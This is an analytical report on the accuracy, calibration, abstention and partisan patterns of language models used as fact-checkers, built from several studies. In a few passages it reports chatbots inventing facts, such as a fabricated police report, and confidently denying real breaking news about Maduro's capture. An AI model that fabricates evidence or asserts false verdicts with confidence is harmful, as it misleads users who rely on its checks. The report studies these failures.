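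The scores in question are accuracy and F1. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and equals twice the number of falsehoods caught, divided by that same number plus all the errors. Take the 1,569 claims about culture, of which 323 were false. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an accuracy of 82.75 percent, which means about 271 errors. Its F1 was 27.57 percent, which with 271 errors means that it caught about 52 falsehoods. It must then have missed the other 271, so practically all of its errors were missed falsehoods and it raised almost no false flags. (If F1 instead counted true claims as the positive class, the model would need to have judged more false claims correctly than the set contains.)

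The same calculation for all seven subjects in the test gives the approximate rates below. The models were given a few worked examples and told to reason step by step.

| Model | False claims missed | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83% | 1% |

GPT-4o is the most accurate of the four models and also produces the most false flags. A platform where about half the claims were false, as they were here, would do better with Qwen-2.5-72B if it considered a false flag four times as bad as a missed falsehood.

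At least one small model, from Meta, tended to rate English claims as false too often. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) had 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek rate 6,137 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "true" to "pants on fire". The weakest was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Its precision and recall for each rating imply that it called about seven in ten claims "mostly false". It must have given a rating of mostly false or worse to at least 1,000 of the 2,456 claims that PolitiFact had rated half true or better.

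Most of the 15 models did poorly when they answered from memory. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact rating on 27 percent of the claims, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, matched it on 42 percent. Answering "mostly true" instead of "true" counts as a full error, so these figures understate how well the models judged whether a claim was broadly true. A version of GPT-4o with web search reached 77 percent. Search did not help Google's models, which rarely cited any page.

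DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models the six summaries of PolitiFact articles that best matched each claim. The score for GPT-4o with search rose to 92 percent. It was right on 95 percent of the "true" claims and 98 percent of the "false" ones, so it had no noticeable bias toward either rating. Its main error was rating "pants on fire" claims as merely "false". Across models, the average gain in macro F1 (the mean F1 over the six ratings) was 233 percent.

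This result shows that a curated archive works well for claims that professionals have already checked. DeVerna and colleagues also take it as evidence that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough once they have it, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98 percent of the claims, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the rating. Ordinary search offered a similar shortcut, since 46 percent of the answers from GPT-4o with search cited the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Testing whether the models can weigh evidence would require removing the verdicts from the summaries and measuring how much of the gain remains.

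### How refusals change the ranking

In the largest of the four studies, the results depend heavily on how abstentions are scored. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, had five models judge 61,514 claims in 30 languages as true or false, without search, and allowed "no verdict" as an answer. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3 percent, but refused to judge 43 percent of the claims. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 62.7 percent accurate and refused to judge 10.4 percent.

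GPT-4o answered only 57 percent of the claims, so its 73.3 percent accuracy must be the share of answered claims that it got right, not the share of all claims. Multiplying accuracy by the share of claims answered gives the share of all claims that a model got right. That share is 41.8 percent for GPT-4o (0.733 × 0.570) and 56.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B (0.627 × 0.896), so the ranking of the two models reverses if refusals count as failures. The table shows this share for all five models.

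| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on answered claims | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 62.7% | 56.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

(The paper gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy as 62.73 percent in one place and 63.82 in another. The ranking is the same with either figure.)

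Neither scoring method suits every purpose, because a model can raise its score by refusing difficult claims if only answered claims count, or by guessing if refusals count as failures. A compromise is to give one point for a right verdict and none for a refusal, and to subtract a penalty for a wrong verdict. GPT-4o then beats Llama 3.1 8B if the penalty is more than about 0.8 points, so it is the better choice of the two for anyone who thinks a wrong verdict does at least as much harm as a right one does good. It beats its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only if the penalty is more than about 1.6 points.

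Accuracy on answered claims is also hard to compare across models because each model answered a different set. If GPT-4o skipped hard claims that Llama 3.1 8B attempted, some of GPT-4o's lead comes from answering easier claims. Comparing the two only on claims that both answered would remove this advantage, but it would not measure their accuracy on the rest.

The same issue affects the best-known number from NewsGuard's monitor. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated falsehoods 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over the same year, as the chatbots gained web search, their non-responses fell from 31 percent to zero. The remaining answers were debunks, which also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. An earlier edition, *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), combined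 repetitions and non-responses into a "fail" rate. By that measure, the chatbots improved over the year, as failures fell from 49 to 35 percent.

NewsGuard's headline is still defensible, because repeating a falsehood is usually worse than declining to answer. The share of answered questions in which the chatbots repeated a falsehood also rose, from 26 to 35 percent. But mostly the chatbots had started answering questions they used to refuse, rather than becoming worse at recognising falsehoods they used to catch, and they got some of those new answers wrong. GPT-4o did much the same when Yao and colleagues gave it search results.

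### What pushes a verdict towards "false"

A model that knows nothing about an event can abstain, or it can treat its ignorance as a sign that the event never happened. Yao and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters by comparing national and local news. When GPT-4o judged its own stories from memory, it failed on 39 percent of the national claims and 80 percent of the local ones. However, the researchers counted abstentions and badly reasoned answers as failures, so the comparison shows that unfamiliar events are hard for a model, but not that it calls them false.

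A better hint comes from the 114 claims for which Google returned nothing. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and got 64 right. Yao and colleagues suspect that the instructions led it to do this, because they introduced the search results and then listed none. The model may have taken this to mean that nothing supported the claim. Guessing "false" would also explain the good score, since most of the claims were false. If Tannery Bridge closed an hour ago and no website has reported it yet, the same habit would lead a model to call a true report of the closure false. This explanation remains a guess, because Yao and colleagues did not vary the wording. Someone could test it by rerunning the claims with a sentence saying that the search had failed and that this was no evidence either way.

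Guo and colleagues give an example of a model making the same mistake when answering from memory. It rejected the claim that moderate mahjong playing can prevent dementia on the grounds that the World Health Organization had not announced it. They classify this as excessive caution, which accounts for 424 of the 4,463 flawed explanations that led to wrong verdicts in their sample, far fewer than the 1,571 attributed to invented facts.

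Test sets can also make a model that leans towards answering "false" seem better at checking facts than it is. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they doubt. PolitiFact had rated 60 percent of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' sample mostly false or worse, so a model that always answered "false" would score 60 percent. Developers who tune a model on such a set may make their product lean towards "false", as described in the last section, although none of the four studies tested this.

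The mix of claims also makes some findings hard to interpret. Saju and colleagues found that all five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims that sounded like opinions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65 percent on the first kind and 79 percent on the second. They suggest that models rely on tone and plausibility instead of knowledge. They may be right, but a model that tended to answer "false" would show the same gap if the opinion-like claims were more often false. Separate error rates for true and false claims would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give them.

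Which way a model appears to err also depends on how the tester treats middle ratings. PolitiFact calls a claim half true if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A tester who allows only two answers must count such claims as either true or false. If they count as false, a model that answers "true" to one of them has missed a falsehood. If they count as true, a model that answers "false" has raised a false flag. In DeVerna and colleagues' sample, 907 of the 6,137 claims were half true, and counting them as false raises the share of false claims from 60 percent to 75.

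Saju and colleagues counted partly false and misleading claims as false, and found that GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict were half as high on these claims as on plainly false ones. This is consistent with the model sometimes giving credit for the true part of a claim. A platform that adopts the same rule will label partly true posts "false", and the people who wrote them will probably consider the label a false flag.

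### What pushes a verdict towards "true"

People often ask about a claim in a way that assumes it is true, and models tend to accept the assumption. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends using leading prompts on the grounds that some users come to a chatbot to confirm what they already believe. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a model accepted an invented story that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, and cited a police report that did not exist. More than 60 percent of flawed explanations of plausible-sounding misinformation presented the claim as fact.

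Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by turning claims that models had got wrong into questions. GPT-4o then invented facts in only 14 percent of its answers. This is the most direct test of the cause in the four studies, but it probably overstates the benefit. Models would do better on average on a second attempt at these claims, even with the same wording. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually gets a better answer. The test also measured invented facts rather than verdicts, and a model can stop inventing facts without changing its verdict. A study could isolate the effect of wording by asking about true and false claims in both forms and comparing the verdicts. NPR's pairs of neutral and leading questions come close to this, but they don't include true claims.

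A model with search can also mistake repetition for confirmation. In June 2025 a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had carried the story, and it filled the search results. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated it as fact. Ten pages that copied one mistaken article are no better evidence than the article itself, but a model that counts pages will treat them as ten independent sources.

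Propagandists can exploit this. NewsGuard says that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. The method works best in what researchers call a data void, a subject that only the people spreading the falsehood have written about. NPR cites a supporting working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. NPR also found that Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story. Neither result proves that the bad sources caused the errors, since a story with few reliable sources may also be harder to check in other ways. An experiment could test this by giving a model the same claim with different numbers of copied pages.

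Missing evidence explains only part of the problem. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. But when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims, several gave misinformation even though the charity had already published articles about those images and claims. The chatbots may have missed the articles or given more weight to other pages.

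A small error inside a true story may be especially easy to miss. With search, GPT-4o accepted 68 of Yao and colleagues' false claims, up from 29 without it. Many of these claims were wrong only in a detail. For example, Aryna Sabalenka played the 2024 Australian Open final at Rod Laver Arena. A search for the claim that she played it at Margaret Court Arena will return many pages about the final, and a model that checks the event but overlooks the court will label the claim true. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the many errors they blamed on irrelevant results.

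### Whether there is a general direction

GPT-4o appears in all four studies, but it didn't err in the same direction in each. When it judged Yao and colleagues' claims from memory and gave a verdict, it was wrong about 12 percent of the false claims and 3 percent of the true ones, so it leaned towards "true". With search, the figures were 15 and 18 percent, a slight lean towards "false" that could be due to chance. On Guo and colleagues' Chinese claims, it leaned clearly towards "false": its error rate was more than twice as high on true claims as on false ones. The studies differ in language, instructions and kind of claim, so it is impossible to say which of these caused the difference.

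The evidence therefore doesn't support a general correction, such as discounting every "false" verdict because models are too suspicious, or every "true" one because they are too trusting. An operator has to measure both error rates on claims like its own, with the search tool and instructions it will use, and measure them again when any of these changes. Most of the effort should probably go into collecting true claims, because fact-checkers' archives contain too few of them. If the real false-flag rate is about 5 percent, an operator needs roughly 450 true claims to estimate it to within 2 percentage points.

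## Confidence and disagreement on contested claims

Error rates describe how a model performs over many claims, but a platform has to decide about one post at a time. The threshold rule bases that decision on the model's estimated probability that the post is false, so its reliability depends on how accurate the estimate is. Estimates are hardest to test on contested claims because professional fact-checkers often disagree about them.

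### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model judges 100 posts to be false. It gives 60 of these verdicts with 90 percent confidence and gets 42 right, or 70 percent. It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right, or 60 percent. The model is overconfident about the first 60 posts and well calibrated on the rest.

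Expected calibration error turns such gaps into one number. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the example, the gap is 0.2 for 60 percent of the verdicts and zero for the others:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12

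The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A right verdict at 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, while a wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81, so confident mistakes are expensive. For all 100 verdicts:

(42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.246

This model's Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every verdict a confidence of 0.5. If it had stated 0.7 instead of 0.9, its calibration error would be zero, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.222 because its confidence scores still wouldn't distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones very well.

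Suppose a platform considers a false flag four times as bad as a missed falsehood, and therefore flags posts the model rates above 0.8. It flags all 60 posts that the model rated at 0.9, but only 70 percent of them are false. The threshold suits the platform's values, but the model's overconfidence leads the platform to flag posts it should have left alone. If a missed falsehood does one unit of harm, the 18 false flags do 72 units, whereas leaving all 60 posts unlabelled would have done 42.

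An operator who has checked a sample of verdicts can correct for this by reading every 0.9 as 0.7. The correction may fail on contested claims, because a model can be much less accurate on them than its average suggests. A model might give 100 verdicts at 0.9 confidence, with 80 on plain claims and 20 on contested ones. If it gets 78 of the plain claims and 12 of the contested ones right, it is right 90 percent of the time overall and its calibration error is zero, but it is right on only 60 percent of the contested claims.

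A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of extracting confidence from a language model on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The paper's own method compares the probability the model assigns to a statement after an introduction that calls it factual with the probability after one that calls it false. The method's calibration error was 0.16 in English and only 0.06 in Hindi. But in Hindi a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one just 58 percent of the time, against 78 percent in English. The Hindi Brier score was 0.248, close to the 0.25 that answering 50 percent every time would produce. The Hindi estimates were probably well calibrated because they stayed near 50 percent, but such similar estimates give a platform little reason to flag one post over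 another.

### What "correct" means when people disagree

Calibration compares verdicts with right answers, which assumes that right answers exist. For contested claims that depends on why people disagree.

Sometimes the evidence on a claim is mixed. For example, a survey of shopkeepers might support the claim that closing Tannery Bridge has cut trade in the old town, while card-payment data might count against it. The claim is either true or false, but a checker can only judge how strongly the current evidence supports each answer. The best verdict is then a probability or "unsure". Once the answers to many such claims are known, researchers can test how well calibrated the verdicts were. Two fact-checkers who read the same material may both have done good work even if one concludes "unsure" and the other "probably false".

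More evidence doesn't help when a claim's wording is ambiguous. If a bridge is shut to lorries but open to cars, "Tannery Bridge is closed" is true for lorry drivers but false for car drivers. A verdict can be correct only for a stated reading, so the explanation matters more than the label. Ratings between true and false let checkers show that a claim is partly right. Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025), in *FACT5*, argue that a choice between two labels oversimplifies complex statements, and they built a test of 150 real statements with five ordered ratings. A finer scale describes partly right claims better, but it has more boundaries between ratings, and two checkers who agree on every fact can still rate a claim differently.

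A dispute about values has no correct verdict. Whether a council was wrong to close a bridge depends on how one weighs safety against trade. A model can check the facts that each side relies on, but it shouldn't mark the conclusion true or false. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University that asked models to choose candidates in nearly 500 races. Grok recommended the Republican 92 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way. That figure is good evidence of a political lean, but it isn't an error rate, because no fact-check could show who deserved the vote. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its recommendations seem to have depended heavily on what it found online.

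A single post can raise all these problems. "The council's reckless closure of Tannery Bridge has ruined the old town" contains a value judgement ("reckless"), a vague word ("ruined") and a causal claim on which the evidence may be mixed. Two fact-checkers could rate it differently because they judged different parts.

This helps explain why professional fact-checkers agree only modestly. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found in *@Grok Is This True?* that fact-checkers rating 100 posts from X agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. If each post had exactly one correct rating, at least one of the two fact-checkers would be wrong whenever they disagreed, so the 36 percent disagreement rate would mean that the average fact-checker was wrong on at least 18 percent of posts. The true error rate could be lower if some posts had two defensible ratings, but the agreement rate alone isn't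 enough to determine whether they did.

A model can agree with human fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other. If fact-checkers choose between two ratings and each independently picks the correct one 80 percent of the time, any two of them will agree 68 percent of the time. A model that was always right would agree with each of them 80 percent of the time. A model that only matches the rate of human agreement is therefore comparable to one more fact-checker, and could still be less accurate than a panel of them.

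### Small models that answer too readily

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, asked nine models about 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that 174 fact-checking organisations had already rated. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama-2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview, and none could search the web. Newer models have since replaced all nine. For most of the test, the researchers asked questions as an ordinary user would, such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim.

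Larger models were more accurate when they gave a definite verdict, but they gave one less often. Up to 89 percent of GPT-4o's definite verdicts were correct, but it gave them on fewer than 40 percent of the harder claims. Llama-2 7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88 percent of claims, but only about 60 percent of those verdicts were correct. The published averages for Portuguese claims are roughly as follows.

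| | Right | Wrong | No definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22% | 5% | 73% |
| Llama-2 7B | 52% | 30% | 18% |

The small model would have given a user more than twice as many right answers and about six times as many wrong ones, with nothing to show which were which.

Qazi and colleagues liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate themselves. The comparison is loose because they measured confidence as the share of claims on which a model gave a definite answer. A model that answered 88 percent of claims and was right on 60 percent of those would be perfectly calibrated if it stated a confidence of 0.6 each time. The researchers also counted any answer containing "probably" or "partly" as no verdict, so a model that hedged sensibly looked unconfident. They did show that small models gave definite answers that were often wrong, which is what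 matters to a reader who sees only the answer.

Accuracy was up to 4.3 percent lower on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones. The gap between regions was larger, with five of the nine models, including o1-preview, 6 to 12 percent less accurate on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North. The larger models also gave 22 to 28 percent fewer definite verdicts on claims about the Global South, although o1-preview gave only 12 percent fewer. Compared with someone checking claims about the Global North, a fact-checker working on the Global South would have got fewer definite answers from a large model and more wrong answers from a small one.

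Price made this worse by giving organisations with little money a strong reason to use the models that erred most. At late-2024 rates, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview and less than 10 cents with the smallest models. o1-preview offered a better compromise, giving definite verdicts on 72 percent of claims and getting 84 percent of those right. Newer models are probably better and cheaper, but the regional gap may persist if it comes from a shortage of training text, as Qazi and colleagues suspect.

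These results provide little evidence about contested claims, because Qazi and colleagues left most of them out. They kept only claims that fact-checkers had rated plainly true or plainly false, and excluded those with ratings such as "lacks context". This left 137,393 of the 241,547 distinct claims they had collected. The models would presumably have done worse on the other 43 percent, though it would also have been harder to decide what counted as a mistake.

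### How often five current models disagree

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, includes contested claims and recent models but has no right answers to check the models' verdicts against. Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking service, produced the study with co-authors at Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot, but it published the verdicts on every claim, so anyone can recount them.

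The researchers took 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to Lenz and gave them to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Each model had to choose between true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false and false, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. All five returned a usable verdict on 997 claims. (Claude Fable 5 failed on 145 of the claims, and an older Claude model filled in for it.)

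The models gave differing verdicts on 63 percent of the claims, but in nearly two-thirds of those cases the verdicts were only one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". On 23 percent of claims, at least two models were two or more steps apart. On 34 claims, or 3 percent, one model answered "true" and another "false".

Some of the disagreement comes from how each model uses the scale. Gemini rated 83 percent of claims plain "true" or "false", while Sonar did so for 43 percent and used the three middle ratings for the rest. The two gave the same verdict on only 49 percent of claims, compared with 76 percent for Gemini and Grok. The models also had no "unsure" option, so they had to pick a rating even when they lacked evidence. The researchers argue that a low confidence score could indicate doubt.

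The models gave 76 percent of their answers a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. If every claim had exactly one correct rating, the five models gave at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, or about 23 percent, even assuming that the most popular rating was always correct. A reader who took a confidence of 9 to mean a 90 percent chance of being right would therefore probably be misled. The models were not necessarily overconfident, though, because the scale never defined a 9 that way and many of the errors would be only one step on the rating scale.

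The same confidence score also means different things from different models. Gemini gave 69 percent of its answers a 10, while Claude Fable 5 did so for 18 percent. Gemini also gave 24 answers the minimum score of 1. All 24 were an unqualified "true" or "false", and the models' answers differed by two or more steps on almost none of those claims. Gemini was probably using 1 to mean complete certainty, as on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who sent every low-scoring answer to a person for review would have included some of the easiest claims.

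Although one model's confidence is hard to interpret, the lowest confidence score among all five helped indicate how likely they were to disagree. On the 451 claims where every model gave a confidence of 9 or 10, their ratings were two or more steps apart only 3 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for the other 546 claims. Disagreement was most common when the majority chose a middle rating. All five models agreed about half the time when most chose "true" or "false", but only 5 percent of the time when most chose "mostly true".

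An operator could use this to find contested claims without knowing the answers, though it would have to pay for five models. It still can't assume a claim is safe when all five agree, because models often make the same mistakes. Some disagreement also comes from the claims themselves. According to the study, human annotators working on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims for testing fact-checking systems, reached an agreement score of 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

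### What happened when X users asked

Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied verdicts that users had requested, using data on all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These requests were 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. According to Indicator, "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

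When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, or about one in seven, one rated the post true and the other false. Any two of Lenz's five models were that far apart on only 3 percent of claims. The comparison is rough because the Lenz models were newer, were given tidied-up versions of the claims and had more ratings to choose from.

On the 100 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok's bot agreed with them 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, both significantly below the 64.0 percent agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's programming interface (API) did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the human rate. Rand gives 64 percent for Grok 4 in a summary on Bluesky. This result is encouraging, but a difference of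 several points could easily go undetected in a sample of 100 posts.

It also means that tests of a model through its API may overstate how well the public product performs. The public bot may have had different instructions, or run on an older model for part of the period. Renault and colleagues' finding doesn't show which. An operator would have to test the bot's public replies to know how good they were.

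An agreement rate doesn't show whether the bots flagged true claims or missed false ones. An earlier draft of the study partly addressed this by comparing the bots with Community Notes. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that of the posts Community Notes had deemed misleading, the bots judged between 21 and 28 percent to be true. If the notes were right, those were missed falsehoods. But some may be ambiguous posts, since a post can mislead by leaving something out even when every word in it is true.

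By Rand's figures, Republicans were 59 percent more likely than Democrats to use Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats were 16 percent more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Since the bots often disagree, supporters of the two parties may receive different verdicts on the same post.

The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a fact-check by a language model made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

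### Whether more flags on one party's posts show bias

Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Republicans were also about twice as likely to be the target of a request, and users of both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts. Such gaps in ratings can result from bias, as critics of fact-checking often conclude, or from one side posting more falsehoods, as its defenders often conclude. The number of flags can't show which is the cause.

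The invented figures below show this for two parties, A and B, with 1,000 posts each. In the first two columns, A posts twice as many falsehoods and the checker treats both parties alike. In the last two, the parties are equally accurate, but the checker wrongly flags 6 percent of A's true posts and 2 percent of B's.

| | A, less accurate | B, more accurate | A, biased checker | B, biased checker |
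|---|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| False flags | 18 | 19 | 57 | 19 |
| All flags | 98 | 59 | 97 | 59 |
| Precision | 82% | 68% | 41% | 68% |

The flag totals are almost identical in the two cases, but precision differs. Flags on party A's posts should be right more often than flags on party B's if A really posts more falsehoods, and less often if the checker is biased against A.

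Community Notes offers a rough version of this test. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, examined 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans wrote two-thirds of the flagged posts. Raters with different points of view found 10 percent of the proposed notes on Republicans' posts helpful, and 7 percent of those on Democrats' posts. If note writers had simply been harsher on Republicans, they would probably have proposed more weak notes about them, and raters would have approved a smaller share.

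Those figures also imply that people proposed about 1.4 times as many notes on Republicans' posts. The two-to-one gap therefore arises partly from which posts volunteers chose to annotate. According to MIT News, users of X's crowd fact-checking tool were much more likely to check posts that expressed political views different from their own, although about 80 percent of the posts they chose were misleading. The gap may also reflect how much each party's supporters post, since if one side posts twice as much, it will collect twice as many flags at the same rate of error.

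Subject matter could add to the difference. Republicans wrote 81 percent of the flagged posts about health but 63 percent of those about the economy. A model that flagged health claims too readily would put more false flags on Republicans even if it had no information about who wrote each post. That would be unfair, but the remedy would be to change how the model handles health claims.

Mosleh concluded from the Community Notes study that political bias among fact-checkers or academics can't explain the asymmetry. That is right about those two groups, since neither made the ratings. The bots add a little more support, because even Musk's own chatbot rates Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, but the two models were trained on similar text, so their ratings aren't independent evidence. Professionals, volunteers and models all find the same asymmetry, so a real difference in accuracy among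 the posts that people choose to check seems more likely than not. Its size is uncertain, and bias may also contribute to the asymmetry.

Better evidence would start with a random sample of posts from each party, because users choose which posts to report or ask about. A politically mixed panel would rate the posts without seeing who wrote them or which party they supported. The operator would then compare the model's false-flag and missed-falsehood rates for each party within the same subject. If these rates were equal but the model flagged one party's posts more often, that would suggest a real difference in accuracy between the parties' posts. A higher false-flag rate for one party would show that the model wrongly flags its supporters' accurate posts more often, even if they also post more falsehoods.

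An experiment could test whether the name on a post affects a model's verdict by giving the model the same post twice, once under a Republican's name and once under a Democrat's. Even if the verdict stayed the same, the model could still be stricter about claims that one side tends to make, so the researchers would also need matched pairs of claims, such as one that exaggerates crime under a Democratic mayor and one that exaggerates it by the same amount under a Republican. Posts that are misleading rather than false would be the hardest to match, because the panel would first have to agree on what an ambiguous post meant.

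## Verdicts on news that is still changing

A claim about current events can be hard to judge even when everyone agrees on what it means. The evidence may not exist yet, and the facts may change after the model gives its verdict.

### How time causes errors

Suppose Tannery Bridge closes on Monday and reopens on Thursday. A model's training data ends months before most people use it, so a model that answers without searching may take its ignorance of these events as a sign that they didn't happen.

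Chatbots made this mistake in January 2026, when the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, WIRED asked four chatbots about the capture, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It blamed the user's supposed confusion on "social media misinformation", among other things. Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. One of the denials described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which suggests it came from old text. All these products could in theory look up the news, but a chatbot that searches only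 when it seems necessary may skip the search if it already has a confident answer from memory.

Searching helps only if somebody has published something accurate. At 8:15 the only source on Tannery Bridge may be a driver's post saying it is closed, and at 8:30 a radio station may wrongly report that only one lane is shut. A model that trusts the station will wrongly flag the driver's post as false. If the station instead wrongly reports that the bridge has collapsed, the model may confirm a post that repeats the error. Even when accurate reports exist, the search may return an outdated page.

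A correct verdict can also go out of date. If the model confirms the closure on Monday, the bridge reopens on Thursday, and the label is still there on Friday, drivers who see it will avoid an open bridge. Better searching or reasoning might have prevented the false flag based on the radio report, which was wrong from the start. But however good the model was, someone or something would have had to check again to keep Monday's label accurate.

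An operator should measure how many verdicts were wrong when given and, separately, how many people saw a label after it had gone out of date. Checking Monday's verdict against Friday's facts would count a correct verdict as an error, but checking it only against Monday's facts would leave out the drivers who were misled on Friday. Putting a date in the claim avoids some of this trouble. "Tannery Bridge closed on Monday" stays true after the bridge reopens on Thursday, unlike "Tannery Bridge is closed".

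### LiveFact: the same claims with more evidence

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how models' verdicts change as evidence arrives. They took 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025 and collected 25,064 pieces of evidence about them. For each event, they made three sets of evidence, each containing everything published up to a cutoff: three days before the headline date, the end of that date, or three days after it.

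OpenAI's o4-mini model then wrote 4,392 claims about the events, of which about a third are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. The fake claims contain invented details, while the ambiguous ones add something to the news that is hard to confirm, such as a politician's private motive. The researchers reviewed every claim in at least three rounds.

Models had to answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous", and Xu and colleagues scored them in two ways. Classification mode uses the claim's final status as the right answer at every cut-off. Inference mode uses the answer supported by the evidence available at each cut-off. Suppose a claim about a summit is true, but nobody could have confirmed it at the first cut-off, three days earlier. The right answer at that cut-off is "real" in classification mode and "ambiguous" in inference mode. The table shows the right answers in inference mode.

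| Evidence published up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The "ambiguous" column mixes claims that nobody could settle yet with claims that may never have an answer. o4-mini wrote 1,473 of the claims to be hard to verify at any time. The other 2,225 were undecided at the first cut-off, but only 125 of them were still undecided by the end of the headline day, and only 16 three days later. Checking again is worthwhile for undecided claims but does little for hard-to-verify ones, such as a claim about someone's private motive.

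Xu and colleagues tested 22 models and averaged twelve scores for each, covering accuracy and macro F1 in both modes at all three cut-offs. Four models averaged between 71.5 and 72.4 percent, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the highest. Thirteen averaged between 50 and 69.5 percent, and five below 23 percent, mainly because those five didn't answer in the required format. The table gives the accuracy of eight models and of an imaginary program that answers "ambiguous" every time.

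| Model | 3 days before, classification | 3 days before, inference | Headline day, inference | 3 days after, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 67% | 80% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 62% | 79% | 82% |
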